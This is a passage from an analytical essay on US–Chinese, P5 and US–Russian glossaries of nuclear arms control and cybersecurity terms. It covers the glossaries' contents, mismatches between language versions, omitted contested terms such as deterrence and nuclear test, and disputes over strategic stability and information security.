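Four of the 21 strategy terms on the first 41 pages have no definition, note or pointer: "launch-on-warning", "launch-under-attack", "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" and "nuclear blackmail". Presumably the teams thought the translations were obvious, which they are, but the policies behind the terms are much less obvious.

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. It is unclear whether a country that has promised no first use may do this. Its government could argue that the enemy used nuclear weapons first by launching them. A critic would reply that warnings can be false, and that launching on a false one would start a nuclear war. The Chinese term for launch-on-warning, 预警即发射, is as accurate as the one for no-first-use, but two delegations that disagreed about whether the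 promise allows launch on warning would not discover this from either entry.

An accurate translation can also fail to convey a word's tone. The glossary pairs "hegemonism" with *bàquánzhǔyì* (霸权主义) without comment. Chinese officials have often used the term to condemn American conduct. An American who does not know this may take the word for a term from political theory and miss the accusation.

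A list of equivalent terms therefore seems most useful to interpreters, who need to translate quickly and consistently, and to scientists, whose terms mostly refer to things they can measure. Someone trying to predict what the other government would do in a crisis needs the notes, which only a minority of entries have. Adding notes to every entry would have made the project far slower, and the teams might not have agreed on what to write for a term such as no-first-use.

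### Use and follow-up

The teams planned to review the list about a year after publication and to keep updating an online version that showed every change. They also planned further discussions of how key terms were used in current American and Chinese policy, which might have filled some gaps in the bare entries.

The National Academies' summary of the project confirms that reviews of the project's impact took place and that the two sides added a few terms. It does not list the new terms, give the reviews' findings, or name any interpreter, negotiator or government office that used the book. The only result it reports is the link to the P5 glossary.

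The print run and the free electronic edition show that the glossary was easy to get, but not that people relied on it. Testimony from interpreters or official documents that cite its definitions would be better evidence. Records of later meetings between CISAC and CSGAC might be best, because the two groups compiled the glossary after repeatedly misunderstanding each other, and the records could show whether they misunderstood each other less often afterwards.

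## The five nuclear powers' glossary, 2009–2026

The National Academies reported only one result of the 2008 glossary, a similar glossary among governments, which the P5 published in 2015 and added to in 2022. All five had to accept every definition, so the two editions give a fair idea of how much rival governments can agree on when only wording is at stake.

### From London to two editions

The five governments held their first joint conference on confidence-building and disarmament in London in September 2009, at Britain's invitation. They set up a working group on nuclear terms in 2011 and put China in charge. According to the P5 Working Group's foreword to the glossary's first edition, the group met in Beijing for two days each September from 2012 to 2014, and its experts stayed in touch between meetings. China Atomic Energy Press in Beijing published the glossary in April 2015. China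 then submitted it to that year's NPT Review Conference on behalf of all five, with a covering letter titled *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015).

The five agreed on a second phase at a conference in Beijing in January 2019. The group met three more times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and finished the new edition in 2021. China submitted it on 31 December 2021, four days before the next Review Conference was due to open. The pandemic then delayed the conference until August 2022.

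China hosted six of the seven meetings, and its submission for the P5 Working Group directed readers to copies of both editions on the website of its UN mission. The foreword to the first edition credits "the leadership" of China. The foreword to the second describes China as "coordinating" the work over the same years, and the Chinese, French and Russian texts changed in the same way. Another delegation may have objected to "leadership", or China may have preferred the more modest word. "Coordinating" is also more accurate, because the group worked by consensus and China could not impose definitions.

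Running the glossary suited China because the country could contribute to transparency without giving any numbers. China publishes no figure for its nuclear warheads, and the United States has long pressed it to be more open.

Still, English was probably the drafting language. The terms in most groups of entries are in English alphabetical order, and each entry appears first in English, then in Chinese, French and Russian.

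### Did the 2008 glossary lead to it?

The National Academies' claim is plausible but hard to confirm. The Academies unveiled the 2008 glossary less than a year before the London conference. Scientists from China's nuclear weapons academy had just spent about two years matching terms with Americans, and China then took charge of a very similar project, so someone in Beijing probably made the connection.

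The published texts do not confirm it, though. Neither foreword mentions the 2008 glossary. Neither edition names the experts who wrote it, so readers cannot check whether anyone from the 2008 teams took part. The contents overlap mainly in physics and nuclear materials, where any two nuclear glossaries would overlap. The 2008 glossary's more distinctive terms, such as "active defence", "limited deterrence", "hegemonism" and "one-point safety", have no entry in either P5 edition.

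Even without the 2008 glossary, the five would have needed something to report. In May 2010 the NPT Review Conference adopted an action plan and, in Action 5, asked the nuclear-weapon states to make progress on seven matters and report back. Both forewords present the glossary as a step towards carrying out Action 5.

The action plan probably created the demand, and the 2008 glossary probably showed American and Chinese officials one way to meet it. It is therefore reasonable to say that the 2008 glossary helped bring about the five powers' glossary, though "led to" seems too strong.

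### What the two editions contain

| Chapter | Entries in 2015 | Entries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and disarmament | 15 | 9 |
| Testing and monitoring | 25 | 4 |
| Production of nuclear material | 28 | 7 |
| Non-proliferation | 55, of which 16 on verification | 6 |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 10 |
| Safety and security | 15 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | No separate chapter | 12 |
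| Appendix | 62 | 2 |
| Total | 227 | 60 |

The total for 2015 is a little inflated because it includes 40 appendix entries that only give the names of organisations and treaties in four languages. Without them, there are 187 terms.

The space each subject gets is more revealing than the number of entries. The 2015 glossary gave much more space to other countries' obligations than to those of the five states themselves. The non-proliferation chapter filled 103 of the 214 pages, and most of it concerns the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant mainly to ensure that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. The chapter on arms control and disarmament, which concerns the five states' own weapons, filled ten pages.

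The 2022 edition has 60 entries, and none of the headwords appears in the 2015 edition. The English foreword's "60 new terms" and the Chinese foreword's total of 60 entries are therefore both correct. The second edition supplements the first but does not replace it, because it has entries for "detonator" and "spent fuel" but none for "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear disarmament". Together, the two editions have 287 entries.

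Only four of the 287 terms (1.4%) come under "Strategic Policy". The 2015 edition has "nuclear parity", and the 2022 edition adds "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances". Strategy terms made up almost 5% of the first half of the English section of the 2008 glossary. The unofficial experts who wrote that glossary could record a disagreement in a note, which the five governments did not allow in theirs.

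The second phase was also much slower. The group produced 227 entries in the first phase, which had three meetings, and 60 in the second, which had four. The pandemic may explain part of the slowdown, and the easiest terms were already in the first edition.

### Where the definitions came from

The five powers agreed on a single definition of "nuclear weapon", for which the 2008 teams had needed four. It covers a weapon assembly that can cause an explosion and massive destruction through the sudden release of energy from self-sustaining fission, fusion or both. The Chinese version uses the word *shāshāng* (杀伤), which means killing and wounding, while the English, French and Russian versions mention only damage and destruction. The difference is curious but unlikely to matter legally.

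The P5 Working Group borrowed much of the second edition. In 25 of the 60 entries, it quotes a document that the IAEA wrote or circulated, and in two more it cites the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. All 16 entries on safeguards, safety and security come from the IAEA. Borrowing made consensus easier, as it had in 2008, because the five powers had already accepted most of these definitions elsewhere.

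The glossary defines some terms with numbers. Uranium is "high enriched" if at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235, and graphite is "nuclear grade" if it meets stated limits on purity and density. These figures are the same in all four languages. The arms control chapters contain no such figures in either edition.

Several of the weapons entries closely follow US–Russian arms treaties. The 2015 edition defines a submarine-launched ballistic missile as one "of a type, any one of which" has been in a submarine or launched from one. START I uses the same kind of counting rule for bombers and almost the same wording for submarine missiles, but it also requires the missiles to have a range of more than 600 kilometres. The five powers left out this range requirement. They defined a launcher for intercontinental missiles but not the missiles themselves, which the US–Russian treaties define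 as land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

"Perimeter-portal continuous monitoring", which entered the glossary in 2022, has a similar history. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. These treaties have no authentic Chinese text, so the glossary provides previously unavailable Chinese wording for a few tested treaty definitions, which the American, Russian and Chinese governments have all accepted. Drafters could start from this wording if China ever joins a treaty of this kind.

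### Terms for inspecting a warhead

The 2022 chapter on verification seems the most useful part of either edition. Its 12 entries include most of the vocabulary two states would need for one to verify that the other had dismantled a warhead.

Suppose the host declares that a closed container holds a certain kind of warhead. The inspectors begin with "confirmation of item", comparing the object with its declared features. A detailed radiation measurement could show whether they match, but it could also reveal the weapon's design. The two sides therefore place an "information barrier" between the measurement and the inspectors. This is a set of hardware, software or procedures that lets through only what the inspection requires, which could be as little as a green or red light.

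Both sides have reason to distrust the equipment. The inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show a pass every time, so they use "equipment authentication" to check that it works and that nobody has altered it. The host, which may fear a hidden transmitter, uses "equipment certification" to check that the device is safe, has no covert functions and will not leak secrets.

In this entry, authentication is *rènzhèng* (认证) and certification is *jiàndìng* (鉴定). But in everyday Chinese, *rènzhèng* often means certification, as when a laboratory certifies a product. An interpreter with an ordinary dictionary could easily confuse the inspectors' check with the host's, and each delegation would think the other had agreed to something it had not. The interpreter can avoid this by using the glossary.

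After confirming the item, the inspectors attach a "tag", which identifies it, and a "seal", which shows whether anyone has opened the container. These help maintain the "chain of custody", the measures that ensure the item arriving at the dismantlement hall is the one the inspectors confirmed.

The last step is "nuclear warhead dismantlement", which the five defined as taking a warhead apart, including separating the high explosive from the nuclear material. The definition does not require destroying either, so a state could dismantle a warhead, store the parts and reassemble them later. In 2010 all NPT parties committed to the principle of irreversibility in carrying out their treaty obligations, and many non-nuclear-weapon states would want a definition of dismantlement to reflect it.

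### Differences between the four languages

In most entries the definition is the same in all four languages, but there are exceptions in both editions.

| Term and edition | English text | Different text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile, 2015 | A missile of a type, any one of which has been in or launched from a submarine | French: a missile of any type, contained in or launched from a submarine |
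| Decoupled underground nuclear explosion, 2015 | An explosion in a cavity large enough to weaken the seismic signal | Chinese: an explosion carried out in such a cavity in order to weaken the signal |
| Nuclear stockpile stewardship, 2015 | A programme to maintain a country's warheads without explosive tests | French: the headword calls it an American programme |
| Spontaneous fission, 2015 | Otherwise the same as fission caused by neutrons | Russian: completely different from fission caused by neutrons |
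| Nuclear declaratory policy, 2022 | Publicly declared policy related to nuclear forces | Russian: publicly declared policy related to the use of nuclear forces |
| Warhead and re-entry vehicle, 2022 | Two terms | Russian: *boyegolovka* for both |
| Safeguards conclusions, 2022 | A conclusion about the absence of undeclared production | Russian: a conclusion about its presence |
| Arrangement, 2022 | An international arrangement | French: a legally non-binding arrangement, in five entries |

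The French definition of a submarine-launched missile omits the English version's rule that missiles are counted by type. If a navy keeps 20 spare missiles in a depot and has never loaded them onto a submarine, they are still submarine-launched missiles under the English text, because others of their type have been to sea. The French text most naturally covers only missiles that have themselves been in a submarine or left one, so a limit based on it would not apply to the 20 spares.

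A state can try to hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches distant seismometers. The English definition of such a "decoupled explosion" requires only that the cavity be large enough to have this effect, while the Chinese definition requires that someone chose the cavity to weaken the shock. A government accused of a hidden test could say that it used an old mine for convenience, and under the Chinese wording its accusers would have to prove its intent.

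The Russian definition of declaratory policy looks narrower than the English, because it refers to policy on the use of nuclear forces, while the English refers to policy "related to nuclear forces". Britain's announcement in March 2021 that it would raise the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads fits the English definition, but less clearly the Russian one. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the Russian noun in the entry, *ispolzovanie*, can mean use in a general sense. Russian officials usually use another word, *primenenie*, when they write about firing nuclear weapons.

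In the first edition, published in 2015, the Russian text used *boyezaryad* (боезаряд) for a warhead, the explosive device itself, and *boyegolovka* (боеголовка) for the re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the device back through the atmosphere. The 2022 edition uses *boyegolovka* for both. The glossary's definitions make clear which is meant, but a treaty limit on *boyegolovki* might not. Bombs dropped from aircraft contain nuclear explosive devices but have no re-entry vehicles, so they would count towards the limit only if the word meant the explosive device.

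The French addition to "arrangement" may have been deliberate. In English-language diplomacy, an "arrangement" is usually a political understanding rather than a binding "agreement". French drafters seem to have spelled this out because they doubted that their own word conveyed it. However, the French entry for "verification measure" uses "arrangement" without the addition, which makes it look like a different term.

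The Russian entries on spontaneous fission and safeguards conclusions reverse the meaning of the English, much as the Chinese and English definitions of "false-alarm rate" contradicted each other in 2008. Both Russian reversals are almost certainly mistakes. In the safeguards entry, somebody probably typed *prisutstviya* ("presence") for *otsutstviya* ("absence"). The five governments had years to find these errors but may not have looked hard, since nothing depended on the result. Neither foreword states which language prevails if the texts differ.

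### What consensus left out

Neither edition has an entry for deterrence, strategic stability or no-first-use. Each term is the subject of a dispute that the five states could hardly have settled in a glossary.

The 2015 edition has separate entries for atmospheric, underwater, underground, tunnel and shaft tests, but none for "nuclear test" or "nuclear explosion". The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term either. The United States takes the ban to cover any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. American officials have accused Russia and China of carrying out tiny tests that break this standard, and both deny it.

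The five powers did not define a nuclear test, though they could have done so using "supercriticality", which their appendix defines as the state in which each fission produces more than one further fission on average. A definition of a nuclear test would have mattered more than most of those the group did write, but it would also have meant taking a position on what the five states' own weapons laboratories may do.

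They also defined positive security assurances but not negative ones. A positive assurance is a promise to help a non-nuclear-weapon state if someone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons, and the entry closely follows the language of a 1995 Security Council resolution. A negative assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against such a state. Non-nuclear-weapon states have asked for legally binding negative assurances for decades. China gives this promise unconditionally, while the other four attach conditions, so any common definition would have had to include the conditions or leave them out.

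When the five defined a contested term, they tended to define it broadly. They define "nuclear disarmament" as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons "and any measure contributing hereto", so a government could describe almost any modest step as disarmament. The Chinese version is even broader because it refers to a process *aimed at* such a world, rather than one leading to it.

The entry for "nuclear arms reduction" is similarly broad. It covers a decrease in warheads that are deployed "and/or" non-deployed, and strategic "and/or" non-strategic. If a state moves 100 warheads from its missiles into storage, its deployed total falls by 100, which seems to qualify as a reduction even though its stockpile stays the same size. Some part of the definition fits the record of each of the five states, which is presumably why all of them could accept it.

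The 2015 appendix defines "transparency" as a state's voluntary disclosure of information about its security policies. The 2022 entry for "transparency measure" is somewhat stronger, since it allows for measures that states have agreed on and mentions information about plans, activities and capabilities. Neither definition would oblige China to publish the size of its arsenal, or any other state to publish more than it does now.

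### Confidence, contact and the charge of substitution

American officials made one of the two main arguments for the glossary. They said that a disarmament treaty among all five powers would one day need agreed definitions, so it made sense to begin early. The verification chapter partly supports this argument, but the rest of the glossary supports it less, because the five left out the terms a treaty would depend on most.

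The other argument is that regular work on a dull subject gets officials into the habit of talking to each other. The group did keep meeting when relations were bad. It met in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, and in August 2019, the month the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Few other channels brought nuclear experts from all five governments together at such times. It is much less clear that the habit helped with anything else. There is no publicly known case in which officials who knew each other from the glossary talks cleared up a misunderstanding or began work on something harder.

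Non-nuclear-weapon states and disarmament analysts have been less impressed. They charge that the five offered a list of words in place of disarmament. The best evidence for this is Action 5, whose seven items include reducing the global stockpile, giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in military doctrine, and considering non-nuclear states' interest in taking weapons off high alert. In their forewords, the five quote only the last item, to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence", which was probably the easiest to meet.

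Their conduct outside the working group does not help their case. By most outside estimates, China's arsenal more than doubled between 2011 and 2025, and Britain raised the cap on its warhead stockpile while the working group was finishing the second edition. Many other governments had already lost patience by July 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the five took part in the negotiations.

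It would be unfair to blame the glossary for the lack of disarmament. The working group did not displace any negotiation on offer among the five, and its few dozen experts, who met for two days a year, took no resources that arms reductions needed. The United States and Russia were also carrying out New START during the first phase and met its limits by 2018. The glossary gave the five something to show at Review Conferences, which may have made inaction slightly more comfortable, but they seem unlikely to have done more without it.

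### Use since 2015

No treaty or intergovernmental agreement appears to be based on either edition. The 2017 ban treaty was the most obvious opportunity, but its negotiators chose to leave "nuclear weapon" undefined, even though all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted a definition two years earlier. The five were boycotting the talks, so the negotiators had little to gain from adopting their language.

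The five powers have not clearly used the definitions. On 3 January 2022, three days after China submitted the second edition, their leaders issued a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state. The new glossary describes de-targeting as a peacetime measure that concerns missiles and national territory, but the leaders' statement on targeting includes none of these limits. It is unclear whether they were promising more than the glossary's "de-target" or assuming its limits without mentioning them, and the glossary's disclaimer means no government has to clarify.

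The disclaimer probably discourages use of the glossary in general. The five powers added a statement to it that meanings may differ in other contexts, which any government can point to when a diplomat cites an entry against it.

Eight of the borrowed entries quote the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and nine quote the 2018 edition of its safety glossary. The IAEA replaced both editions in 2022, the year printed on the cover of the P5 glossary, so a specialist who wants the current definitions would do better to consult the IAEA. The P5 glossary also has no Arabic or Spanish text, although the five states wanted it to make discussions with non-nuclear-weapon states easier, and many of those states work in one of these languages.

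The glossary's remaining possible use is as a reference for interpreters and officials, which would leave few public traces. Its verification terms and Chinese versions of treaty definitions are good enough to be worth consulting, but it is not known whether anyone does. The same is true of the 2008 glossary.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The five presented the glossary to two Review Conferences, neither of which reached agreement. A third conference failed in May 2026. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Goodman concludes that Review Conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) also attributes the 2026 failure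 to disputes among the parties.

The deadlock over Iran's nuclear programme shows how little shared definitions can do to resolve such a dispute. The five had agreed, in four languages, on what high enriched uranium is, what counts as undeclared nuclear material and when the IAEA may conclude that a state has none. These terms cover much of the technical side of the dispute, but they do not determine what Iran has done, whether it may enrich uranium or what other states may do to stop it.

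In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) finds that divisions remained in all three areas of the treaty: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states have kept up some contact. They were consulting in the autumn while President Trump talked of denuclearization, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

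There is no public sign of a third phase of the glossary. In 2015 the five powers wrote that they intended to "revise and update" it in due course, and they started work four years later. In 2022 they wrote only that they would continue discussing its topics and issues. If they resume work, a definition of "nuclear test" would be far more useful than another set of reactor terms, but also far harder to agree on.

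## Disputes over deterrence, strategic stability and information security

Translation has not settled the disputes over deterrence, strategic stability and information security. The P5 left the first two terms out of both editions of their glossary, although both have standard translations in Chinese and Russian. Russia and the United States have argued about "information security" since 1998, even though the term translates word for word.

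To find out what a dispute over a term like "deterrence" is about, one can ban the term and have each side state what it wants in other words. Philosophers call the dispute verbal if it then disappears and substantive if it remains. A good glossary can end a verbal dispute, but in a substantive one it can only show the two sides what they disagree about.

### *Wēishè* in Chinese military writing

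The 2008 US–Chinese teams kept *wēishè* (威慑), the Chinese word for deterrence, separate from compellence, the use of threats to make an adversary do something. Chinese military writers do not separate the two as clearly. Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, quotes the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, which gives strategic *wēishè* the functions of stopping an opponent from doing something and forcing an opponent to do something. Dean Cheng, an American analyst of the Chinese military, found a similar definition in the encyclopedia of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), where the aim is "to compel an opponent to submit".

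*Wēishè* also covers more kinds of action than most Americans would expect. Rice lists eight military activities from the 2020 textbook: creating an atmosphere of war, displaying advanced weapons, holding exercises, making new deployments, raising readiness, launching information attacks, imposing military restrictions on an opponent and carrying out warning strikes. An American officer whose forces had just been hit by a warning strike would probably say that deterrence had failed, while a Chinese officer could say that *wēishè* was under way.

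Cheng noted in the Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* that the Chinese themselves translate *wēishè* as "deterrence". So an American who reads in an official translation that China is strengthening its deterrent may take this to mean only that China wants to prevent attacks. The view that *wēishè* means more than this has since reached policymakers. In a speech published by the Australian Embassy in Washington, the speaker recalled telling an audience at the US National Defense University in 2024 that the Chinese concept was much broader than deterrence.

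The Chinese term *wēishè*, usually translated as "deterrence", has similar origins to the English word. Its two characters mean roughly "might" and "to cow", while "deter" comes from a Latin verb meaning to frighten away. Neither origin specifies whether the threat is meant to prevent an action or force one. English-speaking strategists narrowed their term in the 1960s, when Thomas Schelling coined "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary act. Rice suggests that *wēishè* may be closest to Schelling's broader idea of coercion, which includes both deterrence and compellence. If so, "coercion" is a fairly good translation, and the confusion comes from using "deterrence" instead.

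### Is the difference overstated?

Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, sees "great commonality" between Chinese and American theories of deterrence. He accepts in *Peace Through Strength*, published by War on the Rocks, that the Chinese concept includes compelling action as well as preventing it. But the 2005 English edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* names three conditions for deterrence: adequate forces, the will to use them, and communication between the two sides. Admiral Harry Harris, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, used almost the same formula: capability times resolve times signalling. Rice, who stresses the breadth of *wēishè*, also finds its foundations "not so dissimilar" to classic Western theory.

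The difference also seems smaller in nuclear matters, which the 2008 teams were writing about. According to Sundquist (2023), China has traditionally held that it can prevent nuclear threats if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Sundquist does find an explicit role for compellence in China's conventional deterrence. The 2008 definition of nuclear deterrence may therefore describe Chinese thinking quite well, even if the general definition of *wēishè* is too narrow.

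Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University, said the P5 glossary lacked concepts that mattered for understanding how Chinese and American thinking diverged. His list, reported in 2016 by The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, covered the distinction between deterrence and compellence, arms races, and the distinction between threats and security challenges. Li was right that the 2015 edition has no entry for deterrence.

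Li doubted that anyone could always apply the distinction between deterrence and compellence, but did not dismiss it. If one country launches a conventional attack and the other threatens to use nuclear weapons unless it stops, two reasonable definitions classify the threat differently. Li defined deterrence as keeping the status quo and compellence as changing it, so the threat looks like deterrence, since it defends the situation that existed before the attack. The 2008 teams wrote that compellence aims to stop an action already under way, which would make the same threat compellence.

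The two other items on Li's list, threats and arms races, involve similar differences. Li said that Americans see a threat where an actor has both the capability and the intent to harm them, while China sees a security challenge in any potentially dangerous situation, whatever the intent. Li's example was an American nuclear warhead for destroying buried targets. Americans thought it posed no threat to China because they meant it for North Korea, but the Chinese thought it made nuclear use more likely and so harmed their security. Li also said that China thinks of an arms race as a contest for global hegemony like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. A country with that view could expand its arsenal quickly and still deny that it was in an arms race.

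The remaining dispute over deterrence is mostly about territory. American ships and aircraft have long operated near China's coast, and Blasko thinks it safe to assume that the PLA has the job of deterring close reconnaissance there. An American officer might call this compellence, because China is trying to stop something the United States already does, while a Chinese officer might call it deterrence, because China is protecting what it regards as its rights. Even if both sides stopped using these words, they would still disagree about where American ships may sail. Blasko adds that the United States regards its own activities in the South China Sea as deterrent but does not credit China with the same aim.

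### Strategic stability

"Strategic stability" has literal equivalents in Russian (*strategicheskaya stabilnost*) and Chinese (*zhànlüè wěndìng*, 战略稳定), but the states differ on what can upset it.

In the narrow American sense, strategic stability means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. McDowell, in *Stability by Any Other Name*, calls these two parts crisis stability and arms race stability. McDowell traces the idea to a joint US-Soviet statement of June 1990, the first text in which the two governments agreed on the term. They promised to seek agreements that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also called for an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, so the link between missile defence and stability was not a later Russian invention.

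The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review applied the narrow sense to American missiles by reducing each land-based one to a single warhead. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, destroying 100 missiles takes 200 warheads. That attack would eliminate 300 warheads if each missile carried three, which might be tempting, but only 100 if each carried one, leaving the attacker worse off. In one passage, however, the review also described alliances and broad political relationships as the foundation of strategic stability.

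Russia's military doctrine of the same year had a longer list. The main military dangers it named included attempts to destabilise individual states and regions and to undermine strategic stability. McDowell thinks this probably referred to the "colour revolutions", the protest movements that had brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The list also included strategic missile defences, weapons in space and non-nuclear precision weapons.

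The military items on this list can fit the narrow sense. If an American first strike destroyed most of Russia's missiles, a modest defence might stop many of the few remaining, which would make striking first more attractive. American officials replied that their defences were meant for regional threats such as North Korea. The two governments could have accepted the same definition and still disagreed about what the interceptors were for and what they could do.

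China set out its view of strategic stability in a 2016 joint declaration with Russia. The two presidents complained that others treated strategic stability as "a purely military concept in the field of nuclear weapons". They wanted the term to include respect for international law on the use of force and coercive measures, respect for states' legitimate interests, and non-interference in other countries' affairs. McDowell connects these conditions with Western sanctions, Crimea, the South China Sea and criticism over human rights. Because China wrote the declaration with Russia, the text may differ from what Chinese officials would have written alone, but China did endorse the broader meaning.

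Keith Payne and Michaela Dodge (2021), analysts at a conservative American institute, argue in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* that this language is lip service that reassures Western audiences while Russia and China pursue aggressive aims. That may be true of some speeches, but it fits the 2016 declaration poorly, because China and Russia openly rejected the Western meaning in it.

Payne and Dodge are more persuasive about their own country. They write that Americans have no agreed, contemporary understanding of strategic stability, and they reject much of the Cold War version. In that version, missile defences were destabilising because they might weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. Payne and Dodge consider some missile defence stabilising because it makes limited nuclear threats less useful. They also quote Schelling, who helped develop the Cold War theory and wrote in 2013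 that it was difficult even to know how many meanings the term had. Americans disagree about what strategic stability means even in English, so translation can't be the main problem.

Russia's complaints about missile defences, weapons in space and non-nuclear precision weapons stayed much the same as it moved away from the term "strategic stability". Its 2014 military doctrine mostly replaced the term with "global and regional stability", and its 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence used neither phrase.

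The dispute over strategic stability is therefore mainly substantive. A narrow definition would limit talks to nuclear weapons, while a broad one would let Russia or China put sanctions and foreign support for protesters on the agenda. McDowell argues that the United States would have to reverse several major policies if it accepted the 2016 conditions. American experts in the Brookings AI dialogue, who wrote their own definition of strategic stability in 2025, also had to decide how broad to make it.

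### Information security

*Compilation of Existing Cybersecurity and Information Security Related Definitions* (Maurer and Morgus, 2014) collects official definitions from many governments. Those from four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are shortened here.

| Government and year | What it means by information security |
|---|---|
| Russia, 2000 | Protection of national interests in the "information sphere", including the constitutional order, political and social stability, and the country's spiritual renewal |
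| China, 2006 | Concern with weak infrastructure and, equally, with political, economic, military, social and cultural problems that arise from misuse of information technology |
| United States, 2011 | Protection of information and information systems against unauthorised access or modification, and against denial of service to authorised users |
| United Kingdom, 2013 | Confidentiality, availability and integrity of information in cyberspace |

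Suppose a foreign website publishes accurate reports of government corruption, and citizens protest. The American definition does not apply because nobody has broken into a computer. Russian officials could argue that the reports threaten political stability and are therefore a matter of information security. RSIS (2013), a school of international studies in Singapore, summed up the difference by noting that the Russian term covers both "bits and words".

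Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution on "information weapons", which the United States did not support. Over the next decade several bodies tried to write a US–Russian glossary of cyber terms. According to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*, these attempts stalled on the first essential term, "cybersecurity", because the Russians did not want to discuss it apart from information security and the Americans wanted to avoid a discussion that might include censorship.

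### The EastWest–Moscow glossary

The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute overcame this obstacle in April 2011 by agreeing to treat "cyber" as one part of "information". The Russians could then accept a list of cyber terms without giving up their view that information security was broader, and the Americans could leave the broader subject for later. Karl Rauscher led the American experts and Valery Yaschenko led the Russian experts in this Track 2 work.

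Their *Critical Terminology Foundations* defined 20 terms in English and Russian. Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011) lists them all. Six terms describe the setting, such as "cyberspace" and "critical cyber infrastructure". Five are what the teams called modes of aggravation, including "cyber crime", "cyber war" and, rather oddly, "cybersecurity". The other nine concern attack and defence.

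The teams defined cybersecurity as cyberspace's ability to resist intentional and unintentional threats, and to respond and recover. An American would probably take "threats" to mean hostile code, failures and accidents. But the definition does not limit threats to these, and the teams had defined cyberspace as a medium through which information passes, so a Russian official could still argue that a hostile message was a threat. Much of the old disagreement over the meaning of "cybersecurity" may now be over the meaning of "threats".

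Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russian security, also found that the English and Russian definitions of some entries did not match. In *Russia and Cyber Security*, Giles (2012) gives the example of "cyber warfare", which in English means cyberattacks that state actors authorise in conjunction with a government campaign, but in Russian means cyberattacks by states, groups of states or organised political groups as part of a military campaign.

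If a rebel movement attacked a power grid during a civil war without any state's approval, that would be cyber warfare only under the Russian-language definition. Only the English one would cover a government that combined cyberattacks with sanctions, but used no military force, to put pressure on a neighbour.

Giles called the glossary a step backward because it gave an impression of agreement where none existed. That criticism seems fair for "cyber warfare", since a negotiator who trusted the entry would be worse off than one who had no glossary and asked what the term meant. It is harder to accept as a judgment of the whole project, because it rests on one example. Agreeing to treat cyber as part of information did let the two teams work on a subject where earlier groups had failed.

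At a meeting in Brussels, Yaschenko said the teams planned to take up "information security", "information aggression" and "information superiority" next, according to the EastWest Institute. Yaschenko wanted "political" definitions that avoided technical and scientific arguments. The second report, *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014), added 20 terms, for a total of 40. The EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* gives the first report's total as 40, but this conflicts with the institute's 2011 announcement and the published list.

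### Did governments use the forty terms?

Yaschenko said that the first list was already in use around the world, but official texts show little sign of this. In September 2011, less than five months after the first report, Russia and China proposed a UN code of conduct for "information security", and a week later Russia published a draft convention on the subject (Maurer 2011). This showed that Russia wanted the term "information security" in a treaty, which was consistent with the glossary because the glossary had left the broader term open.

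When Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on measures to prevent cyber crises in June 2013, their joint statement used the term "information and communications technologies". That December the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which the United States and Russia both belong, adopted its own measures. Its members noted "the absence of agreed terminology", promised to share lists of their national terms, and hoped to produce a consensus glossary in the longer term. This strongly suggests that they did not regard the EastWest list as settled.

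The same members wrote of security "of and in the use of" ICTs, a clumsy phrase that both sides could sign without agreeing on what it covered. Security *of* these technologies suggests protecting machines and data, which the Americans wanted, while security *in their use* leaves room for the Russian concern with harmful content.

Experts from both countries were still identifying critical terms at a seminar in May 2016, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *RIAC and EWI hold an international seminar* (2016). Russia's 2021 security strategy again used "information security" instead of "cybersecurity", which Defense One's *The Curious Omission in Russia's New Security Strategy* (2021) considers deliberate. Digital Watch's *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021) reports that the two countries nevertheless submitted a joint draft resolution at the UN later that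 year.

### What clarification can and cannot do

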